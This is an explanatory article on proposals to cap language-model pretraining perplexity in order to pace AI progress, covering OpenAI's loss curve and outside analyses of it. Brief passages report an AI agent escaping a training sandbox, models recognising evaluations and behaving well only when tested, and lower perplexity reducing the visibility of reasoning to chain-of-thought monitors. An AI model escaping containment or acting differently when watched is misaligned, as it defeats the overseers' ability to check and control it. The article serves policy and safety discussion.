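# The AI Futures Project's analysis of capping pretraining perplexity to pace AI progress

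## Perplexity, pretraining and the idea of pacing AI

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, published on 2 December 2026, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assessed a simple rule for slowing AI development. Under the rule, no developer would train a model with lower perplexity than today's models for at least the next few months. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. They concluded that the rule would be good but weaker than other proposals for slowing AI, and that it could form part of a larger scheme. They were responding to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had published the company's perplexity figures ten days earlier and called for limits based partly on them.

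### How a language model learns to predict

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens; it might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Pretraining is the first stage of building such a model. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) describes how the developer starts with random numerical weights, has the model predict each token of a real text from the tokens before it, scores the predictions, and adjusts the weights to make the real text more probable. Repeating the prediction, scoring and adjustment over a very large body of text produces a base model, which does little except continue documents. If given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions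 like it, since a list of questions is also a plausible document.

Post-training covers everything the developer does to the model after pretraining, including fine-tuning on example answers and, above all, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens the behaviour that scored well. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model, with its tools and files) lets it apply the knowledge to a job. Perplexity applies only to pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.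 A perplexity cap would therefore restrict pretraining but not post-training.

### Log-perplexity and perplexity

Take a text with N tokens to predict, and let p be the probability that the base model gave to the correct token at each step. Then

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(correct token)

perplexity = exp(L)

L is the log-perplexity. Researchers also call it pretraining loss or cross-entropy loss, and the three names mean the same number here.

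Raschka illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and the model is given "I", so it has three tokens to predict. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token to predict | Model A: p | Model A: −ln p | Model B: p | Model B: −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
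| **Average (L)** | | **2.30** | | **1.61** |

Model A has a perplexity of exp(2.30), or 10, and model B has a perplexity of exp(1.61), or 5. Model A does as well on this sentence as a guesser choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step, and model B does as well as one choosing among five. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. As the probability assigned to a correct token approaches zero, −ln p grows without limit, and a single correct token with a probability of exactly zero makes the perplexity of the whole text infinite.

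The figures in the debate over a cap are much smaller than these.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| 0.70 | 2.01 | 50% |

(The last column is a geometric mean, exp(−L).) At a loss of 0.70, the model is about as uncertain about each token as someone guessing a coin toss. Losses this low are possible because much text is easy to predict, especially computer code, with its closing brackets and repeated variable names. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI's figures come from testing 13 base models on a fixed set of code files from the company's own codebase. OpenAI kept these files out of the training data ("held out") because a model could otherwise score well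 by having memorised them.

An average near 0.7 could come from a text in which four out of five tokens are nearly certain and every fifth gets a probability of only 3%. Nearly all further improvement would then have to come from those hard tokens, and predicting them may depend on working out what a program does. This is one reason to take a drop of a few hundredths seriously. The average also depends on how finely the tokenizer splits text, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's.

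### Prediction as compression, and the floor

Pachocki calls pretraining the training of a "compressor", and treats the word as interchangeable with "predictor". The equivalence is exact, as a method called arithmetic coding shows. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each token, it shrinks the interval to a slice whose share of the interval equals the probability the model gave that token. After "really like chocolate", model A's slice has a width of 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.02, or 0.001. Specifying a point in that slice takes about ten binary digits, because log₂(1000) is close to 10. Model B's slice is eight times wider, so about seven digits are enough. A receiver with the same model can reproduce its predictions step by step and recover the sentence from the digits.

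Better prediction thus means a shorter code. Greene notes that for long texts, arithmetic coding comes within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum for a given model. Pretraining loss is the average length of this code per token, apart from a constant that converts natural logarithms to bits. The receiver also needs the model to decode the text, and the model is an enormous file. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do not count its size, arguing that it becomes negligible when one model compresses enough text.

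Compression also explains why loss cannot fall to zero. In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that no lossless code can, on average, be shorter than the entropy of its source, which is the amount of real unpredictability in it. For a language model this gives

L = H + D

where H is the entropy of the text and D is the extra cost of the model's imperfect predictions. Training can push D towards zero. It cannot touch H, because some of what people write simply does not follow from what came before: a programmer's choice between two equally good variable names, say, or a randomly generated password. H is the irreducible floor. Nobody knows its value for any real body of text, since computing it would require the true probabilities of everything the writers might have written instead.

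This makes it hard to say how much a given fall in loss matters. Suppose a developer reduces loss from 0.76 to 0.70. That would remove more than a third of the remaining reducible loss if the floor were 0.60, but only about an eighth if it were 0.30. Larsen and colleagues list the unknown floor among the difficulties that Pachocki himself raised, though they do not think it is serious, because they favour slowing down now wherever the floor lies.

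### Whether lower loss means a more capable model

Because no one wants next-token prediction done for its own sake, the case for tracking it rests on evidence that models with lower loss are better at other things.

In 2024, Huang and colleagues gathered the best-known evidence. They measured how well 31 public language models from many organisations, including specialised coding and mathematics models, compressed three collections of recent text: web pages, code from GitHub, and mathematics papers. Each collection had about 100 million characters or more. They counted bits per character instead of per token so that models with different tokenizers could be compared. They also tested the models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning. In each of these three areas, the correlation between average score and bits per character was about −0.95, where −1 would put every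 model on a single downward-sloping straight line. Most individual benchmarks showed the same pattern.

The straight-line relationship has held up less well for code, the kind of text OpenAI used. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier comparison with newer coding models and found no clear correlation. This was partly a testing problem, because base models often returned blank or badly formatted answers. The researchers therefore gave each model a little extra training on 4,995 examples, intended to teach it only the expected format. They then found a strong correlation (−0.956) on a wider set of programming tasks, but it was between loss and the *logarithm* of the score rather than the score itself. On such a curve, each equal drop in loss multiplies the score by roughly the same factor, so later drops add more points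 than earlier ones. That can't continue forever, because no benchmark score goes above 100%.

The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity can also do more work without writing out their reasoning. Developers currently rely on reading that written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so lowering perplexity may make models both more capable and harder to oversee.

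Loss tracks ability closely, but holding loss still wouldn't necessarily hold ability still. Among schoolchildren, height correlates with reading skill because both rise with age, yet a drug that stopped children growing would not stop them learning to read. Loss is surely much closer to the causes of ability than height is to those of reading skill. But the developers of the models in these studies were free to improve everything together, and lower loss tended to come with more computing power and better data. Under a cap, developers would put their effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict.

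Huang and colleagues tested only base models, citing a common belief at the time that a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and stays roughly fixed afterwards. Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, have since overturned that belief. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with about equal pretraining losses. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127, and the reasoning model o3 had a score of 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes more broadly from OpenAI's curve that almost all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5, a larger model, as the exception.

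Comparing models from different dates at the same perplexity approximates a cap more closely. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did this statistically for 19 open-weight reasoning models and found that capability at a fixed perplexity still rose about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. Ivanov notes that this evidence is still indirect, because no cap was in place. A real cap might speed up post-training by shifting talent and money into it, but it might also slow post-training by depriving it of better base models to build on. The existing data cannot show which would happen.

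### Why pacing needs a number

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research, security and public institutions can keep up. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, the use of AI to build better AI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Much of this concern is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can check the results. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid letting this happen without human oversight, given how uncertain alignment still is.

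Companies that agree to slow down still have to settle what each must refrain from doing. Rivals will hold back only if they can tell whether the others are holding back too, so they need a quantity that an outsider could measure and a level that nobody may pass. A limit on computing power would miss better training methods, which get more out of the same chips, whereas perplexity reflects both. Pachocki argues that perplexity also applies no matter how much of the development work AI has taken over. Larsen and colleagues add that a concrete metric is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, although they think developers could game perplexity too. They also worry about an overhang, the unused progress that would build up behind a cap.

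A numerical limit would also make it clearer when the slowdown should end. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would keep their models' loss above an agreed level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specified milestone. They would then set the next limit.

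## 22 November 2026: OpenAI publishes its perplexity curve and proposes common limits

Pachocki begins his post by arguing that the intelligence of modern AI systems comes from a single process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. From a distance, he writes, these systems may look like any other software, with engineers adding separate techniques for separate abilities, but those techniques mostly harness the intelligence that this simpler and less interpretable process produces. He concludes that anyone trying to understand the course of AI should track how fast compressors improve.

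### Why he prefers perplexity to benchmarks

This view fits Pachocki's account of how OpenAI came to build reasoning models. In his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, he recalls that a research project called RLSlow produced the first convincing results in mid-2023, which persuaded him and his colleagues that OpenAI could scale up the training of such models. He describes that training as unlocking pretrained models' capability to form their own chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. On this view, even the biggest advance in post-training drew on a capability that models had already gained in pretraining.

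The November post makes the broader claim that "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge is by progress on compression". The word "surprising" matters because in reinforcement learning the developer picks the tasks, so a model that practises programming is expected to get better at it. In pretraining, each new model learns the same task of predicting text, and the developer doesn't choose which capabilities a lower loss will bring. It finds out afterwards what the new base model makes possible.

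Benchmarks are poorly suited to catching abilities of that kind because they cover only what their designers thought to ask about. According to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026), Pachocki also complains that tests of specific tasks go out of date quickly because models soon reach the top scores. Perplexity has been the same measure for years, and in his experience its decline has been a reliable sign of new abilities.

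### The measurements

Companies rarely publish such figures. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated because the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this concern. The chart plots the 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, by date of release or evaluation. The main values below combine Cornelißen's summary with the more precise numbers in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times).

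| Base model | Log-perplexity | What Pachocki reports at about that level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | Fluent conversation; the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | Usable chains of thought; the starting point for reasoning models |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
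| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | None given |

Mowshowitz points out that the curve hardly moves between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that pretraining started improving again with GPT-5.3. Most of the 0.15 drop from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra therefore came within about a year. Outside researchers soon estimated this acceleration at roughly sevenfold.

Some of that shape may come from how OpenAI measured perplexity. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out code is a small sample, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. Mowshowitz also passes on a concern that a change of tokenizer may have distorted the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary, so it can encode the same file in fewer tokens, each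 of which carries more information and is harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, later models would look worse than they were, which would account for part of the flat stretch after GPT-4. The switch could not explain the recent fall, though, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The chart plots perplexity by date, so it also doesn't show what caused the improvement. Raschka would like to see it plotted against the amount of computation used in training, which would show whether OpenAI had found better methods or had mostly used more computation. According to 自由時報, Pachocki attributes the gains of 2026 mainly to long-running research and investment in computing power, and a small part to automation of the research. He therefore does not present the curve as evidence that AI is already improving itself without people.

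### The window from 0.68 to 0.7

Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He does not know what they will be and says that perhaps nobody is testing for them today.

OpenAI's internal model, at 0.732, has already covered almost half the distance from GPT-6.2 Astra to the top of the window, with 0.032 to go. If loss kept falling at its average pace since GPT-5.2, OpenAI would get there in a few months. The extrapolation is much weaker than the measurement of the distance. It rests on a handful of levels that Pachocki matched with abilities after the fact, and there is no mathematical reason to expect something to happen at a loss of 0.7. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where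 on the chart's vertical axis.

Pachocki's urgency comes from what happened in mathematics. Cornelißen reports that soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems began appearing one after another in a single company Slack thread. Pachocki thinks deep learning could see a similar run of breakthroughs, in the basic methods of pretraining, as early as 2027. The jump in mathematics was fairly harmless, but in AI research each breakthrough could lower the loss of the next model, which might then find more breakthroughs. Pachocki doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

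For models in this window, Pachocki also predicts "further degradation" in the dominant forms of alignment auditing, which checks whether a model has the aims its developers intended. Developers read a model's chains of thought and also put it in staged situations to see what it does. Pachocki expects models to recognise more often that they are being evaluated or trained, and a model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test.

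### The proposal

The first of Pachocki's two requests is for the leading developers to have shared norms for evaluating models of this kind and "red-teaming" their safety cases before anyone uses such models. These norms would include common standards of transparency. A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a given use, and red-teaming it means deliberately looking for flaws in the argument. Developers could keep training better models under this part of the plan.

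The other part would restrict training. In the paragraph that Davidmanheim reproduces, Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour "achieves a certain concrete milestone". His one example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He wants an industry standard that sets a first limit, in a metric people can track across companies, and states what developers must achieve before exceeding it. He hopes a series of further limits will follow.

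A developer would measure its base model on the agreed text and compare the result with the limit. Because loss falls gradually during training, the developer could watch it approach the limit and stop in time. The developer would have no such warning of a dangerous ability that appeared only after post-training. Developers would then stay above the limit for as long as it took to build and demonstrate the new monitoring method, whether three months or five years.

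Pachocki's version differs from the rule that the AI Futures Project later analysed, which uses perplexity alone and has a duration in months. His version also includes unspecified "other measurements", so it could in principle restrict progress in post-training too. When critics raised problems on the day of publication, OpenAI staff members Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam replied that the company was not making a specific proposal.

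自由時報 stresses that the 0.68 to 0.7 window is an estimate of where new abilities will appear, and that nobody has adopted it as a safety threshold. On OpenAI's scale, a limit at 0.76 would stop any developer from going beyond the best released model, though OpenAI's internal model has already passed that point. A limit at 0.70 would allow the internal model and at least one further step, and would start to constrain developers just where Pachocki expects surprises.

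### Four difficulties he names himself

Pachocki himself raises the main objections to his metric, including that companies cannot yet compare their numbers. Each company measures loss on its own data, and OpenAI's figures apply only to its own code. OpenAI can hardly solve this by giving rivals its test files, since the files are proprietary and could no longer count as held out. Differences between tokenizers add to the problem, as David Manheim objected within hours, though the OpenAI staff members answered that adjusting for them is not hard. Mowshowitz thinks the numbers would be useful even before anyone solves this, because the change in loss from one model to the next within the same company matters most at first. Each company's own numbers would be enough to track that trend, but a common limit at a single value requires a common scale.

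Perplexity is also separate from the evaluations people use to make decisions. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know if it can break into a hospital's network or help someone make a pathogen, and the company cannot learn either from a loss of 0.74. As Cornelißen summarises the concession, the number is useful only to someone who already believes that lower values bring new abilities. Pachocki's evidence for that belief is OpenAI's own history, but any simple version of it has counterexamples. Cornelißen mentions a January preprint in which Google DeepMind researchers showed that lower perplexity does not automatically mean a better model. Developers might therefore use perplexity to decide when to look for new dangers, but they would still need other tests to find them.

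The strongest objection is that AI can advance through work outside pretraining. Pachocki accepts that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises a model's abilities without lowering perplexity, and his chart supports this, since it is nearly flat through most of the rise of reasoning models. He could reply that GPT-4's base model made those reasoning models possible, but that would mean a base model can have abilities for years before anyone finds out how to draw them out. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have left OpenAI free to make most of the progress that followed. Whether the same would happen now depends on how much more ability developers can draw out of today's base models, which can't be determined from the models' loss.

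The last difficulty is that the floor, the part of the loss that comes from real unpredictability in the text, is unknown. Pachocki notes that small improvements close to the floor would correspond to large jumps. A series of limits equally spaced in loss might therefore allow very unequal steps in ability. For limits that start at 0.73 and fall by 0.03 each time, the table gives the share of the remaining reducible loss that each step would remove under two invented values for the floor.

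| Step | If the floor is 0.60 | If the floor is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 to 0.70 | 23% | 7% |
| 0.70 to 0.67 | 30% | 8% |
| 0.67 to 0.64 | 43% | 8% |

The steps are nearly equal with the lower floor, but with the higher one the third step removes almost twice the share that the first does. Regulators following an even schedule would then be speeding up without knowing it.

### What he leaves open

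Pachocki does not give a level or a start date for the first limit. He also does not say who would measure the models, who would decide that a milestone had been reached, or what would happen to a company that crossed the limit.

Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman returned to the subject in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and say that the first threshold should depend on whether people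 can still monitor what models do. They too do not specify the level, who would inspect developers or what the penalty would be.

OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it). This explains why the company wants a common rule instead of acting alone. Shared limits would keep a cautious company from falling behind in this way, if someone checked and enforced them.

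Developers could find it harder to agree on the milestone than on the number. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Davidmanheim's post, argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If so, developers would have to choose between staying under the first limit for a very long time and accepting weak evidence to get past it. A monitoring method can look excellent simply because it misses what it was built to catch. Pachocki's demand for a concrete milestone therefore helps only if developers write down, before they want to move on, which tests a new monitor must pass and who will run them.

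### First reactions

Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped the field would agree on common limits. He suggested that discussing perplexity could further the goals of the White House Accord, in which AI companies had agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety.

People outside OpenAI welcomed the data more warmly than the idea of a cap. Ajeya Cotra of METR was very glad OpenAI had published the data and hoped others would too. She called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around in many possible pacing schemes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki and added that this was more than Anthropic had shared. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure whether perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than computing power alone,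 because more efficient use of computing power is a large part of what is speeding up AI research.

Stein-Perlman was the most critical of the early commenters. Besides his doubts about the milestone, he expected developers to find ways to raise measured perplexity without losing much of the abilities they care about, and he preferred limits on computing power. Mowshowitz considered perplexity a good candidate for one metric among several and called on Anthropic, Google and the other leading developers to publish their own scores. He noted that Anthropic had said it preferred evaluations of capabilities but had not named a concrete alternative.

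## From 24 November: what outside researchers found in the perplexity data

Within two weeks of Pachocki's post, outside researchers had estimated how fast OpenAI's loss is falling and how much AI would still improve if loss stopped falling. The value of a perplexity cap depends on both. If loss is barely falling, a cap would have almost no effect. If loss is falling quickly but models can also improve in other ways, a cap would affect only part of the progress its supporters want to slow.

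### A break in February 2026

On 24 November, Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the steeper line does not depend on it.

These rates give very different pictures of what a cap would do. Going from 0.76, roughly the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, to 0.70, where Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities to begin, takes a fall of 0.06:

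at the new rate: 0.06 / 0.156 = 0.38 years, or about 4.6 months

at the old rate: 0.06 / 0.022 = 2.7 years

If developers had frozen loss for six months in 2024, they would have given up an improvement of about 0.011 at the old rate. At the new rate, a six-month freeze would give up about 0.078, half the total drop from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

The figure of 7.1 is imprecise, because a fit of this kind estimates a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break from only about a dozen models. METR also gives a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site. If the old rate was 0.022 a year, that range puts the fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at between three and eight months, compared with 2.7 years at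 the old rate.

The line before the break also averages over a very uneven record. GPT-4's loss was 0.073 lower than GPT-3.5's, a drop that would have taken more than three years at 0.022 a year, but GPT-4 followed within about a year. OpenAI's loss then stayed flat for a long time, until GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz pointed out. Because that plateau followed a fast drop brought by a much better base model, there is reason to be cautious about extending the steep line of 2026 far into the future.

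### Delayed work or faster research

A reader who sees loss suddenly falling seven times faster may conclude that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation and considers it a mistake that METR's analysis left it out. gw calls METR's main plot "clickbaity" and thinks many people will see it without reading the details.

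According to gw, OpenAI spent the two years before METR's break failing to scale up pretraining. Its researchers kept finding better methods and its computing power kept growing, but no successful new base model made full use of either. A model known as Spud then appeared in about March 2026, almost exactly at the break. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time.

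The timing after Spud also fits. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, or from an internal model that shares its pretraining. Outside estimates put a company's largest training runs at three to four months. OpenAI could therefore have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and used its spare computing power for a few successively larger runs, some of them overlapping. This explanation does not require AI to have accelerated the research. gw calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" but does not claim that it is definitely true.

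Two pieces of evidence support gw's account. First, 自由時報 reported that Pachocki himself credits automation with only a small part of the gains of 2026. Second, after Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, METR added to its post that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks part of the difference may come from the years before, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling. If gw is right, Anthropic's curve should bend less, because a company that never stalled would have no backlog to release.

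But it gives no obvious reason to expect a bend. If Anthropic's loss did begin falling faster without first stalling, something besides OpenAI's catching up was involved, whether more computing power across the industry, help from AI, or both. METR warns that the curves cannot be compared directly because the companies used different data.

If gw is right, neither of METR's slopes is a good forecast. The old one is too low because it omits research that OpenAI had done but not yet used, and the new one is too high because it attributes years of work to a few months. A rough alternative is the average from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra's in November 2026. Loss fell by 0.152 over that period, or about 0.041 a year.

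| Assumed pace | Fall in loss per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's line before February 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years |
| Average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.041 | 1.5 years |
| METR's line after February 2026 | 0.156 | 4.6 months |

gw's explanation can be tested because a backlog eventually runs out. If the loss of new base models were still falling by about 0.15 a year at the end of 2027, two years of delayed research could hardly be the main cause. OpenAI's internal model has a loss of 0.732, which is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra, or about ten weeks of progress at the new rate, so the fall had not ended by November. This is weak evidence against gw's explanation, which already allows for several scale-ups in a row.

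If gw's account is right, there is also more reason to worry about what happens when a cap ends. OpenAI did not stall on purpose, but its researchers kept working during the stall, and on this account their results then arrived within months. Under a perplexity cap, researchers could keep improving pretraining methods in the same way, without training a model that used them.

### Whether OpenAI's code distorts the curve

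Toby Ord worries about a measurement artefact, which would undermine both the fit and the explanations for it. Ivanov links to Ord's criticism and summarises its main point, which is that OpenAI measured loss on code, and developers now train their models with more focus on code. A model trained on more code will predict code better even if it is no better at anything else.

Suppose a developer keeps its methods and budget the same but replaces some of the web pages in its training data with code. Loss on a test set of code would fall, while loss on ordinary prose might stay the same or rise a little. Someone who saw only the code results would think that pretraining had improved, and a sudden change in the data mixture could look like a break in the trend.

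Ivanov measured the perplexity of open-weight base models, which anyone can download and test, on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, each made up of three datasets. All of the text dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models could not have learned it in training. Perplexities on the three collections correlated strongly, so models that predicted code well usually predicted web text well too. Ivanov concludes that the focus on code does not matter much.

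This makes Ord's worry less likely to explain everything, but it can't rule out a partial distortion. Ivanov's models ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and large models tend to predict every kind of text better than small ones, which alone would produce a strong correlation. A shift of a few hundredths that affected only code would barely change that correlation, but it would be a large share of the fall METR measured at OpenAI. Ivanov also found that perplexities on individual datasets did not always correlate as strongly as those on the larger collections, and OpenAI's test set is a small sample from a single company's codebase.

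OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the same base models' loss on recent prose. If the February 2026 break appeared there too, a greater share of code in training could not explain it.

### Why capability scores show no matching break

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. If lower loss brings more ability, ECI should have started to rise faster when OpenAI's loss started to fall faster. Neither ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) did. METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich addressed the mismatch in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises.

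They think that models differ both in the quality of their base models and in how well they use additional output tokens. A reasoning model that uses them poorly may repeat itself or follow a mistaken idea to the end, while a better one checks its work and tries another approach, so it gets much further with ten times as many tokens. ECI and MCI both let models use output tokens flexibly, so progress in using them can raise the scores even if the base model's loss hardly changes. According to the note, the balance between these two sources of ability has varied among OpenAI's models over time.

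The dates fit this fairly well. The best ECI score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, roughly when reasoning models arrived and the leading developers turned more to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also cites a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on METR's Time Horizon benchmark, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. In 2026, loss fell quickly, but the growth rate of ECI did not change again.

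In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the user nostalgebraist separated the ECI trend by company. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models and did not appear in Anthropic's. Anthropic's trend became about twice as steep in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both speedups, and that Anthropic adopted it later. If so, the bends in ECI mark when each company adopted a post-training method, and there is less reason to expect a bend whenever pretraining improves.

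METR's explanation still needs a coincidence. ECI kept rising at about the same pace in 2026, so gains from the use of output tokens must have slowed at roughly the time that gains from pretraining picked up. This could have happened, for example, because OpenAI had already made the easiest improvements in reasoning. The benchmarks may also miss some of what better pretraining adds. METR had said in the title of its 20 November update that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

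Giving every model the same small budget of output tokens would test the explanation. Scores should then depend more on the base model, and a break should appear in early 2026. If it did not, Ord's suspicion of the loss figures would deserve more weight. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a related result for the earlier acceleration. An index made from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2 showed no speedup, although other measures did. WeirdML V2 allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on working under such restrictions. Whether a speedup appears may therefore depend on what a test lets the models do.

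All of this is tentative. On its *Notes* page, METR describes the notes as "Rough/unpolished research updates and speculation", and Kinniment and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis.

### How fast models improve at the same perplexity

If models can become more able while their loss stays flat, they would also become more able under a cap. Vladimir Ivanov, then working at the research group Aether, tried to measure how quickly ability grows at constant loss. Ivanov gathered 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. These were all the open-weight reasoning models with both an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine Ivanov used.

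For each one, Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of the base model and adjusted it so that differences between tokenizers would not matter. The next step was to fit a linear equation:

ECI = a + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date in years)

The coefficient b measures how scores change with loss among models of the same date, and c measures how scores change with date among models of the same loss. For a cap, c is the coefficient that matters. If two models have equally good base models and one came out a year later, the equation predicts that the later one will score c points higher.

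The coefficients b and c can be estimated separately only if loss and date are not perfectly correlated. The wide range of model sizes helps because a small model from 2026 may have about the same loss as a much larger one from 2025, and comparing them gives some idea of how much the intervening post-training work contributed.

The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). To see what share of normal progress the fixed-perplexity gain represents, Ivanov then used the method behind Epoch AI's own trend to estimate how fast the best open-weight reasoning models were improving overall.

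| Quantity | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points gained per year at fixed perplexity | 6.9 | 4.8 to 9.0 (95% interval) |
| ECI points gained per year by the best open-weight reasoning models | 13.3 | 11.6 to 14.9 (90% interval) |
| Fixed-perplexity gain as a share of the overall gain | 52% | 35% to 75% (95% interval) |

Ivanov got much the same result with each of the three text collections. Simple changes to the method also made little difference. More drastic changes, such as using models from only one company, moved the estimate further, but 52% always stayed within the error bars.

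Ivanov concludes from this that a cap "can at most halve the speed of AI progress", if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which Ivanov calls far from given. A cap would stop the progress that comes from lower loss, but the rest, about 6.9 of the 13.3 points a year, would continue. Ivanov is especially unsure that the result would hold if a cap left post-training and the computing power used while answering as the only ways to improve. Ivanov adds that halving the pace might still be worthwhile and could even be the right amount of slowing.

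If 52% of progress continues during a 12-month cap, as estimated, models gain in that year what they would otherwise have gained in 6.2 months, so the cap delays them by 5.8 months.

| Share of normal progress that continues | Delay from a 6-month cap | Delay from a 12-month cap |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3.9 months | 7.8 months |
| 52% | 2.9 months | 5.8 months |
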